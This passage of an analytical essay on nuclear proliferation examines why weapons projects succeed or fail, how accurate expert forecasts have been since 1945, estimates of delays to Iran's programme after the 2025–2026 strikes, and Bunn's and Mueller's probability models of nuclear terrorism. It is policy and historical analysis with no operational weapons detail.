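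He argues that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor poverty explains the slowdown. The treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, brought inspections and export bans, but these were weak until the early 1990s, and projects were already doing badly in the 1970s and 1980s. The states that failed had a higher average income per person at the start of their projects than the states that succeeded.

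Hymans's own explanation concerns how much control scientists and engineers had over their work. In the American, Soviet, British and French projects, he argues, they had considerable control, and their judgement usually prevailed over political orders. Most of the later projects took place in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a ruler governs through personal loyalty and can interfere in any decision. Such rulers promote flatterers, set teams against each other and demand physically impossible results. The more a ruler wants the bomb, the more he is likely to interfere. If this is right, the two factors in the attribution problem are not independent, because a stronger wish for a bomb can lower the chance of getting one.

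China looks like a counterexample because it was poor and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after its project began, three years ahead of the original target. Hymans credits Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and protected its experts from politics. Hymans argues that if the project had merely kept to its schedule, the Cultural Revolution that began in 1966 would have disrupted it, as it did China's nuclear submarine project.

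This defence risks being circular. If every success in a badly governed state shows that the project had an exceptional manager, and every failure shows that it had a bad one, no outcome could count against the theory. Hymans partly avoids the problem by classifying the state's institutions, which an observer can do before knowing how a project ends. India had a relatively independent civil service and carried out its first nuclear explosion ten years after launching its project, as he would expect. Pakistan and North Korea fit less well, though he claims only that badly governed states take longer and fail more often, not that they can never succeed.

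Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. It spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called the effort "a spectacular failure". Hymans dates the dedicated project from the Israeli air raid of 1981 rather than from the mid-1970s. The raid angered Iraqi scientists, who took up the project with enthusiasm, but years of distrust and domineering leadership demoralized them. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb quickly from highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for civilian use. This attempt also made almost no progress, so a lack of material was not the only obstacle.

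The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also blames poor governance in *Unclear Physics* (2016), a book comparing Iraq with Libya. She places more weight on the weakness of the two states, whose rulers had undermined the institutions they needed to plan and supervise a nuclear weapons program. In her account, though, Iraq came close to a bomb while Libya never did.

Whether Iraq would have succeeded without the Gulf War is therefore in dispute. Hymans thinks the question is mistaken, because Iraq's scientists could have worked undisturbed for another decade only if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. He invaded before he had a bomb, and during the war his regime made its top nuclear workers stay in their facilities as human shields. Hymans infers that Saddam had largely given up on them. If so, difficulty ended the project indirectly, by causing Saddam to lose interest. But his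 other ambitions may instead have ended a slow project that would have worked. The history of Iraq cannot show how much of its failure was due to difficulty, because the effects of difficulty and of Saddam's ambitions are so hard to separate.

Libya achieved less despite having more help. It bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, along with blueprints for a bomb. When Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans takes this as proof that buying parts is very different from making them work. But Libya may have meant the programme partly as a bargaining chip. It would then have had less reason to open the crates, so the unopened equipment could be evidence of weak motivation rather than incompetence.

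In Yugoslavia, the wishes of the scientists mattered as well as those of the government. President Tito ordered them to produce a bomb, and from the early 1950s many young Yugoslavs had trained in leading Western laboratories. Thousands of scientists and engineers, including several key members of the original nuclear team, then left for better careers in the West. The physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons. Carrigan found that successful programmes trained their people abroad. But the skills people gain abroad also open up other careers, and a count of successful programmes leaves out those whose trainees did not return.

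### The four stages of spread

*Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, divides the spread of a technology into four stages and lists what can stall it at each. These stages help show where a state like Libya can lose most of the benefit of equipment and blueprints.

| Stage | What happens | What can stall it |
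|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, sabotage, monitoring, cyber security |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, a weak industrial base, too little money or experience |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to fit it | Poor governance, dependence on foreign parts, weak motivation |
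| Stabilization | Other states contain the effects or reverse them | Arms control, stronger norms, measures that build confidence |

The scheme makes it harder in one respect to separate difficulty from lack of motivation, because motivation matters in the middle of the process as well as at the start. Montgomery cites research suggesting that Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and others explored nuclear weapons but went no further because they had no clear reason to. An outside observer who saw only that a project had stalled might attribute this to technical problems.

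Montgomery tests the scheme on Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which he chose because it should have been an easy case for the view that technology transfers speed up proliferation. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment consortium. He took its centrifuge plans home to Pakistan and later sold technology abroad. In the usual account, his sales lowered the barriers for anyone who could pay. Christopher Clary writes in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (2004), an essay for the Acronym Institute, that Pakistani nuclear technology may have been available to foreign customers for fifteen years before the first reports appeared in 2002. Iran, Libya and North Korea received some of it.

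According to Montgomery, Khan stole incomplete and inaccurate plans for a centrifuge design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans also omitted the designers' reasons for choosing one material or dimension over another. Pakistan dropped its plan for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's and had to change the rest of its enrichment programme to match. Kemp estimates that the resulting machine took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simple designs that states developed themselves.

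Pakistan also lacked the industry to make all the parts, so it had to build a network of foreign suppliers. Its uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other, and Khan worked with little or no supervision. His customers received the difficult design without the knowledge behind it. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how. Iran recognised that the machine was poor but did not manage to test one based on a new design until 2009.

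The network then exposed its customers, because they all needed the same parts and intelligence agencies could look for those parts. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted it. The discovery of the network led to tighter export controls, and knowledge of the design later helped outsiders to sabotage Iran's centrifuges. North Korea did better, choosing a superior Pakistani design and probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges increased the size of its arsenal without bringing forward its first bomb.

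The evidence supports the claim that Khan's network helped its customers much less than the usual account suggests, but not Montgomery's stronger conclusion that the spread of centrifuges through Khan turned out to be a success for nonproliferation. The comparison of six years with two is not quite fair to Khan's design, because many of the countries in the second group had stronger industries than Pakistan, and the machine Pakistan built was more ambitious. Nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken with a simple design of its own, which is the comparison that matters.

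The same uncertainty applies to Iran and Libya. If Kemp is right that almost any state can develop a basic centrifuge, Khan may have diverted Iran from a faster route. But even a poor design helped Iran if it could not have built a centrifuge alone. Libya failed with a complete kit, so it probably would not have done better with nothing. Montgomery's result also depended partly on intelligence agencies deeply infiltrating the network, which they might have failed to do.

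### What the statistics can separate

Many political scientists have tried to explain proliferation using data on all states instead of case histories. A typical dataset has one row for each country in each year and records whether the country sought or had nuclear weapons. Researchers then test whether seeking or having them is associated with factors such as rivalry, alliances, wealth, industrial capacity or type of government.

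In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant. Extreme bounds analysis repeatedly estimates a variable's effect alongside different combinations of other variables to see whether the result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. Random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Only a minority of the variables strongly explained the existing pattern of proliferation, and even fewer improved predictions.

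This is unsurprising given how few cases there are. A dataset can have thousands of rows, but the information in it depends mainly on the number of projects and bombs, since another year in which Sweden does not build a bomb adds very little. By a common rule of thumb, a regression needs about ten events for each variable, so Hymans's seventeen projects can support one or two variables, not 31. Even a simple success rate is uncertain. Three successes in ten projects since 1970 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 60 percent. A technology could double the success rate from 20 to 40 percent without having a detectable effect in a sample that small.

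In principle, statisticians can separate motive from difficulty by first modelling which states start a weapons project and then which of those succeed. Some studies do this, while others combine the two steps. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), for example, counts both pursuing and acquiring weapons as proliferation. That definition is reasonable for asking whether civilian nuclear energy is dangerous, but a result based on it cannot show whether energy programmes affect states' desire for a bomb or their ability to build one.

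Separating the decision to seek nuclear weapons from success in building them doesn't fully solve the problem either, because many of the same factors affect both. A strong industrial base makes success more likely, and a government that expects to succeed is more likely to try. An alliance with the United States may reduce the need for a bomb, and it also gives the United States a way to stop a project that has begun. Montgomery cites evidence that personal dictatorships seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. The average success rate of such states would be too low an estimate for Sweden or Japan, which might succeed easily if they tried.

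The data on difficulty are also crude. The political scientist Scott Sagan complains that colleagues who study how quickly states could get the bomb have often failed to examine the technical factors that determine that speed. A researcher would need to know a project's staff or budget to judge whether it was slow because the work was hard or because the government cared little about it, and those figures are missing for most centrifuge programmes.

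*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow, 2024) adds that most studies assume the causes of proliferation have stayed the same since 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and the strategic environment has changed. Without that assumption, the cases have to be divided by period, which leaves even fewer in each group. Seventeen projects are enough to reveal a change as large as the one Hymans found around 1970, but too few to show how much each possible cause contributed. This is because the states that tried to build weapons after 1970 were more often developing countries under personal rule, and they also faced a new treaty and more outside pressure to stop.

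## How accurate have expert forecasts of nuclear proliferation been?

Seventeen weapons projects are too few to separate the effects of different barriers statistically, so governments have relied on expert judgement. Old forecasts are a way to check that judgement. Predicting when a state will have a bomb requires an assumption about how hard the remaining work is, and the date of the state's first test shows how far off that assumption was. Forecasts of how many states will have a bomb are a less direct check, because the number also depends on how many governments want one.

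### The Soviet bomb

Hardly anyone in Washington doubted that Stalin wanted nuclear weapons, so the first American forecasts were almost entirely about how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to build them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told officials in 1945 that it would take up to twenty years. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the project from Washington, had advised the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a nation with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. A committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck gave the same figure in June 1945, counting from the day the United States revealed the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

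The intelligence agencies' forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were closer than Groves's but still too late. *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings Institution survey of six decades of forecasts (Yusuf 2009), reports that the agencies first estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 the CIA named mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this forecast in a report it circulated five days before the Soviet test.

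The analysts' most probable date was off by four years, which is a large error, but missing the "earliest possible date" was worse. A most probable date is a best guess that nobody expects to be exactly right, whereas calling mid-1950 the earliest possible date in effect ruled out a test in 1949.

Groves based his forecast partly on the difficulty of getting uranium. During the war he had tried to buy up the world's known supplies of good ore, and he believed that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Soviet mining, much of it in occupied eastern Germany, overcame that shortage within a few years. His forecast was the least accurate, even though he knew as well as anyone how hard the American bomb had been to build.

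The scientists' more accurate estimate doesn't clearly show that they had better judgement. Franck's committee was trying to dissuade the government from using the bomb on Japan without warning, and predicting a short American monopoly helped its case. The committee also didn't know that Klaus Fuchs was passing documents to Moscow, so it may have been right partly by luck.

### How many states would follow

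Serious forecasts of which states would next build nuclear weapons began in the late 1950s. In June 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each build a bomb within ten years using their own resources, though Canada was the least inclined to. They ranked China and Israel near the bottom because they thought each would need major foreign help to make even one weapon in that time. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and historians generally date Israel's first weapons to about 1967. Two of the three states that succeeded had been near the bottom of the list. The caveat about foreign help partly excuses the analysts, because France had helped Israel build a reactor and the Soviet Union had trained Chinese engineers.

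Independent experts produced longer lists. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private American research body, ranked countries by their technology and industry. It found twelve that could make two to four plutonium weapons each within five years, and another fourteen that lacked only the skilled people or the money. Israel is not among the 26 countries in Yusuf's account of the study. The British politician Denis Healey, later defence secretary, wrote in the same year that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it was able to. But Canada had not built any, although two British writers judged that it had been capable since 1957.

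In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in a memo that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He added that there might be perhaps many more later, because the cost of the weapons could fall by a factor of two to five. At a press conference the next month, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said a future president might face a world with as many as 25. Yusuf treats Kennedy's figures as counts of new nuclear states, but Kennedy was talking about the total.

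When four states had nuclear weapons, Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 20 by 1975. By that year there were seven, counting Israel and India. Three states had been added, so his warning of 11 to 16 more was about four to five times too high. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

The table below compares six forecasts with what happened. It counts India as a nuclear state from its 1974 nuclear explosion, and it includes South Africa even though South Africa later dismantled its bombs.

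| Forecast | States named | Built weapons in the period | Ever built them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957: able to build a bomb unaided within ten years | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| National Planning Association, 1960: able to build within five years | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| McNamara, 1963: possible nuclear powers within ten years | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| US intelligence, 1966: India soon, three others later | 4 | no fixed period | 3 |
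| Leonard Beaton, 1966: new nuclear states between 1975 and 1995 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975: states with the potential and a motive | 10 | no fixed period | 2 |

Some of these forecasts were about which states could build a bomb rather than which intended to, and they may have been quite accurate about that. Sweden, Canada, Japan and West Germany probably could have built one. Readers, and often the forecasters themselves, went wrong by assuming that a state that could build a bomb would do so. Yusuf blames much of the early pessimism on this emphasis on technology.

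In his memo, McNamara also rated each government's motivation: high for China, moderate to high for Israel and Egypt, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for most of the others. China and Israel, the only states on his list that built weapons within the decade, were among the three he had rated most motivated. Kennedy left these ratings out when he spoke in public, which Yusuf thinks made independent experts more alarmed.

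Yusuf's main finding is that most forecasts were too pessimistic, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1966, for example, Beaton, a British writer on defence, named 24 future nuclear states, of which only Pakistan and South Africa ever built a bomb. The intelligence agencies named India, Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt that year, and all but Egypt built one. But Yusuf judges that from 1965 the agencies were generally as pessimistic as everyone else, and the CIA's 1975 list was nearly as inaccurate as the independent ones.

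Intelligence agencies' access to secrets may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that they have to tell a president which few countries to watch, while independent writers who want to draw attention to a danger have less reason to keep their lists short.

### Surprises and overcorrections

Forecasts that were too high overall could still be too low for particular countries. In 1960 American intelligence correctly expected China to test a bomb between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 analysts pushed the expected date back, possibly by several years, because Soviet aid had slowed and China seemed to be having technical trouble. In 1963 they again thought a test might come sooner, perhaps within the year. They were sure that China would use plutonium because they did not expect it to have enough highly enriched uranium before 1966, but China's first bomb, tested in October 1964, used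 uranium.

Yusuf concludes that the estimates "completely missed China's nuclear progress", which is too harsh given the 1960 forecast. That forecast was good, but analysts abandoned it because they overestimated how much China depended on foreign help. As with the Soviet Union, a determined state beat the earliest date American analysts had thought possible.

Experts failed to foresee India's tests of May 1998 because they misjudged the government's intentions. Everyone knew that India could build a bomb, because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Yet almost nobody expected it to declare itself a nuclear power in 1998, even though the party that had just come to power had promised in its manifesto to reconsider whether India should.

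Before 1991, outsiders also missed most of Iraq's programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War they found a hidden project that employed thousands of people and relied on an enrichment method the United States had given up after the Second World War. The project had achieved little, which Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer attribute largely to poor management, but its size showed how much a state could hide.

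Experts have also overestimated proliferation. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They relied partly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main conclusion. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had decayed since then.

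Analysts who had missed a real programme in 1991 had reason to err on the side of alarm in 2002. Similar swings appear throughout the record. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when they actually had four. In 1962 Beaton and the science writer John Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep capable states from building nuclear weapons. After the Chinese test, Beaton changed his mind and wrote the most pessimistic forecast of the Cold War. The CIA drew up its list of ten a year after India's explosion.

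Forecasters should revise their views when something unexpected happens, but one new nuclear state is weak evidence about twenty others. China's bomb was little help in predicting whether Greece or Finland, both on Beaton's list, would build one.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Defenders of the forecasters can reply that Kennedy and others frightened governments into negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and that the treaty then prevented the predicted spread. On this view, the forecasts could have been sound even though they did not come true, because they described what would happen if governments did not act.

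This reply has some support in what the forecasters said. Kennedy said his figures for 1970 and 1975 would apply "unless we are successful", referring to the talks on banning nuclear tests. McNamara's memo covered the spread of nuclear weapons both with and without such a ban. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a partial ban in August 1963, so the talks at least partly succeeded.

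But the treaty cannot explain why some forecasts were so much worse than others. Beaton and the intelligence agencies both made their forecasts in 1966, before the treaty. If the treaty were the reason a forecast of 24 new nuclear states proved wrong, the agencies' short list should have proved wrong too. Official analysts had also listed Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium in 1960, well before the treaty, as likely to become capable of building a bomb, but saw no sign that any of them wanted one. They thought most European governments would hold back as long as they could trust American security guarantees.

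By 1975 the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for five years, so forecasters could take it into account. The CIA still named ten states that might build nuclear weapons, and two of them did. Part of the difference may be because the United States acted on such warnings. It pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both on the list, to stop their programmes. Nobody can say how many of the other six would have continued without outside pressure, but Spain and Egypt were never close to a bomb.

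Self-defeating warnings are probably part of the explanation, but not the main part. They also make it harder to measure how much protection policy provided, because the actual number of nuclear states is consistent with both a large effect and a small one. If Kennedy's figures were a sound forecast for a world without the treaty and the policies that came with it, that world would have had about four or five times as many new nuclear states by 1975. If the figures were too high, the policies may have achieved very little.

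### A word borrowed from biology

Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that the forecasters shared a mistake that more data would not have corrected. He says most American experts and officials have assumed since the 1960s that the number of nuclear states naturally rises, and have disagreed only about how fast it rises and whether that matters. Even the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist about proliferation, accepted this assumption. He thought a slow increase in the number of nuclear states would make the world safer because more states would deter each other.

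Pelopidas traces the assumption to the word "proliferation". Experts had spoken of the "dissemination" of nuclear weapons until the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the biological term in 1961. In biology, the word describes cells multiplying by division, and it has been associated with cancer since the early twentieth century. Applied to weapons, it leaves out the governments that make the decisions and suggests a process that continues by itself, with one case leading to the next, unless outsiders stop it.

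Forecasters often described proliferation as a chain reaction, in which one country's bomb would lead others to build their own. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains, one of which ran from India and Pakistan through Iran and Saudi Arabia to Egypt, Libya and Israel, and even to Brazil and Argentina. Pakistan did follow India, but almost none of the other steps happened, and Israel already had the bomb.

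Pelopidas argues that the same assumption leads experts to remember the states that unexpectedly built a bomb but forget the larger number that unexpectedly did not, or that gave one up. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, the intelligence services were surprised, and they remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. When nobody found nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that Iraq had sent them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion, and some thought they might be buried or stolen. No inspection can be thorough enough to prove that a country has no nuclear weapons.

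Pelopidas's account of how experts treat awkward evidence is more convincing than his account of the word "proliferation". Forecasters were already listing future nuclear states in 1957, four years before Wohlstetter used the word. They could produce a long list simply by counting countries with enough industry, whatever they called the process. McNamara and the intelligence analysts also considered motives at the same time as, according to Pelopidas, the metaphor was taking hold. The number of nuclear states has risen over the decades, though slowly and with at least one reversal, so the assumption that nuclear weapons keep spreading exaggerates a real trend.

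A better theory of what governments want might improve forecasts. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment to stay in power tend to give up nuclear weapons, while leaders who depend on nationalism and a closed economy are more likely to seek them. Yet she doubts that such a theory can yield firm predictions, and called a 2010 essay on Japan's nuclear future *The Perils of Prediction*. Someone who accepted her theory would still have to forecast who will govern Japan in twenty years and what will keep them in power. Pelopidas notes that even Solingen, a critic of the idea that proliferation spreads by chain reaction, occasionally fears one in Southeast Asia.

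Some recent work forecasts without numbers. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a joint study by two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) identify seven trends that will affect the spread of nuclear weapons over the next ten to twenty years. They expect growing threats, authoritarian leaders and declining trust in American protection to make more governments want nuclear weapons. They also expect the United States to have more trouble stopping them, because sanctions are becoming less effective, its share of the civil nuclear market has shrunk, and rivalry with Russia and China makes cooperation harder. They compare such factors to a patient's risk factors for a heart attack, such as poor diet and high blood pressure.

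None of the seven trends is that the bomb is becoming easier to build, which contrasts sharply with the National Planning Association's method of 1960. Brewer and colleagues look closely at South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey but explicitly do not predict how many nuclear states there will be. This is sensible given the record, but it makes the study hard to test. No new state is known to have built a bomb in the six years since the study appeared, but this neither confirms nor refutes a warning about growing pressure.

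### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme led to new forecasts of how long they would delay a bomb. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan about a week later. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, collected the first estimates of the damage. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the strikes had set Iran back "maybe a few months". The Pentagon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, while the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

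Some of these people were answering different questions. Grossi was talking about restarting enrichment, and the Israeli commission was talking about the ability to build a weapon. The US director of national intelligence, who also said "years", was talking about rebuilding three sites. A country could take years to rebuild its large plants and still need only months to make one bomb from uranium it had already enriched.

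Yet experts also disagree about how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon. Afterwards the estimate was nine months to a year, a delay of roughly six months, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report from May 2026. The estimate had not changed two months into a second war, begun on 28 February 2026, partly because American attacks in that war focused on conventional forces. Eric Brewer, who once led American assessments of Iran's programme, told Reuters that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew. The Israeli journalist Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put the total delay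 at three to five years.

As with earlier programmes, the value of the delay depends on the chance that something ends the attempt in the meantime. If Iran were trying to build a bomb and that chance were 10 percent a year, a six-month delay would have a protective effect of about 1.05, and a four-year delay about 1.5. At 25 percent a year, the figures would be about 1.2 and 3.2.

Much of the dispute is about tacit knowledge. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". The institute's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 people, mostly scientists, who died in the June attacks. The eleven on Israel's list were 60 years old on average, and several had been senior managers. The institute argues that because the programme was so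 secret, probably only a few people knew how all its parts were meant to fit together. Iran had replaced the scientists it lost in earlier assassinations, but those attacks were smaller and more isolated. This time Israel also threatened anyone who might take over the work.

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nonproliferation, disagrees. He said in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* that the blueprints will survive and that the next generation of PhD students "will be able to figure it out". CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* also says that technical knowledge does not go away and that Iran could replace its lost experts over time. But it adds that Israel's estimate of many years should be taken seriously because Israel has penetrated Iranian institutions so thoroughly.

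Earlier programmes suggest that both sides are partly right. British scientists with experience of Los Alamos still had to repeat much of the work, which supports Albright's view that documents and a few survivors are not enough. But Britain succeeded, France did too without known help on design, and Iran has more to start from than either had. Fitzpatrick also accepts that killing scientists will set Iran's programme back for some time. Nobody outside Iran can judge how much the dead men knew that their colleagues did not.

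Events may not settle the matter either. The American estimate is that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb if it decided to. In November 2026, 17 months after the June 2025 strikes, no Iranian bomb was known to exist. This doesn't show that the estimate was too short, because Iran may not have tried. It denies wanting nuclear weapons, and both American intelligence and the IAEA believe that it stopped work on a warhead in 2003. Israel and some experts think it secretly kept parts of that project going.

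Even the facts behind the estimates are uncertain. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the biggest open question is what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates the stockpile at about 440 kilograms, enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. It believes much of the uranium is at Isfahan but has not been able to check. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025, and out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared that year but inspectors had never seen.

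## Can the risk of nuclear terrorism be put into numbers?

Forecasts of nuclear terrorism are harder to check than forecasts that a state will have a bomb by a certain year, because no terrorist group has ever exploded a nuclear weapon and only a handful seem to have tried to get one. Some analysts have therefore divided a terrorist plot into steps, guessed the chance of success at each step and multiplied the guesses together. Others have asked experts for a single figure for the overall risk.

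### Six attempts a decade

The best-known calculation is in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard. Bunn assumes that two groups have decided to attempt nuclear violence and are capable enough to have some chance of success. He gives each group a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or fissile material, which makes 0.6 attempts a year worldwide, or six a decade.

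The model allows four ways of getting the material:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with inside help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

An attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of obtaining the material. Bunn then assumes a 40 percent chance that the group can turn it into a working bomb, and a 70 percent chance that it can deliver and detonate the bomb. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. The risk for the whole world is then

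1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034 in a year, and

1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29 in ten years.

Bunn calls this one plausible set of values and invites readers to substitute their own. Evidence supports some of the values. He counted three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which for two groups means a 10 to 20 percent chance per year that each would make an attempt. He raised this to 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. The known attempts alone would have given a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent, so a substantial part of the 29 percent comes from his allowance for attempts that may not have happened.

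The two main cases, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both tried to buy nuclear weapons or material on the black market, and neither got any. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object that two groups provide very little evidence for estimating how often terrorists will choose the black market and how often they will succeed there. The groups also had little in common. Aum was based mainly in Japan, a rich country with effective police, while al-Qaeda worked across borders, sometimes in broken states and sometimes with a government's support.

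There is even less evidence on the other routes. Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site to steal from it, and no successful insider theft that terrorists appeared to have instigated. The IAEA had documented 18 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but none of the known thefts seems to have involved a real buyer. Bunn warns that this could be a selection effect, since thieves with real buyers may be the ones who don't get caught. He rates transfer from a state as the route least likely to work, because the government would lose control of the weapon and risk overwhelming retaliation.

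Bunn's 40 percent chance of making a working bomb has to reflect everything that the history of weapons programmes suggests about design, manufacture and tacit knowledge. He does not derive the figure, but he cites a 1977 study for the US Congress, which judged that a small group without access to secret documents could potentially make a crude weapon if it had the material. The Nth Country Experiment gives that judgement some support on design, but its physicists did not have to make any parts.

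If the chances of getting the material and of making the bomb are both half what Bunn assumed, the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 8 percent. Few people could say with confidence which pair of guesses is better.

Bunn also uses the model to compare policies, but makes an error that changes the result. He supposes that better counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent, and he reports that the ten-year risk drops to 9.4 percent. His calculation starts from 0.034, the risk per year, instead of 0.056, the chance of success per attempt. With the right number, the ten-year risk is about 15 percent. That is almost the same as the 14 percent he gets from a package of better security at nuclear sites, so the corrected model does not show the advantage for counterterrorism that the published figures suggest.

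### Twenty obstacles

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, used the same kind of arithmetic to argue that people should stop worrying about nuclear terrorism. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he complains that even sceptics tend to call it unlikely but "not impossible". He argues that each step may be possible, but completing the whole series is nearly impossible.

He lists twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome in what he considers the most likely scenario. Five concern getting enriched uranium with the help of corrupt insiders, and two concern taking it out of the country. Another eight concern assembling a skilled team and building the weapon in secret, and the last five concern moving it to the target and setting it off. With even odds at each obstacle, the chance of overcoming all twenty is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

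Michael Levi, whose book *On Nuclear Terrorism* Mueller praises, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar difficulties. He analyses the defences as one layered system instead of multiplying the odds of each step. He stresses that terrorists have to succeed at every stage and the defenders only once, but he still considers nuclear terrorism a real possibility and thinks a good defence can only improve the odds of stopping it.

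A group with an even chance of overcoming each of twenty obstacles has about a one-in-a-million chance of overcoming them all. If it faces only ten obstacles and has an 80 percent chance at each, its chance of overcoming them all rises to about 11 percent.

The results depend heavily on the odds at each step. The last column of this table uses Bunn's six attempts a decade:

| Chance at each step | Ten steps, one attempt | Twenty steps, one attempt | Twenty steps, six attempts |
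|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 54% |

If an attempt takes twenty steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 90 percent makes the whole attempt more than 100,000 times as likely to succeed. Bunn's figure of a 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt corresponds to a chance of about 87 percent at each of Mueller's twenty obstacles. Alarmed and unalarmed analysts may therefore disagree only about whether a group's chance of, for example, keeping its smugglers loyal is closer to 87 percent or to 50, and no record of past attempts is good enough to show which is right.

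### What the multiplication hides

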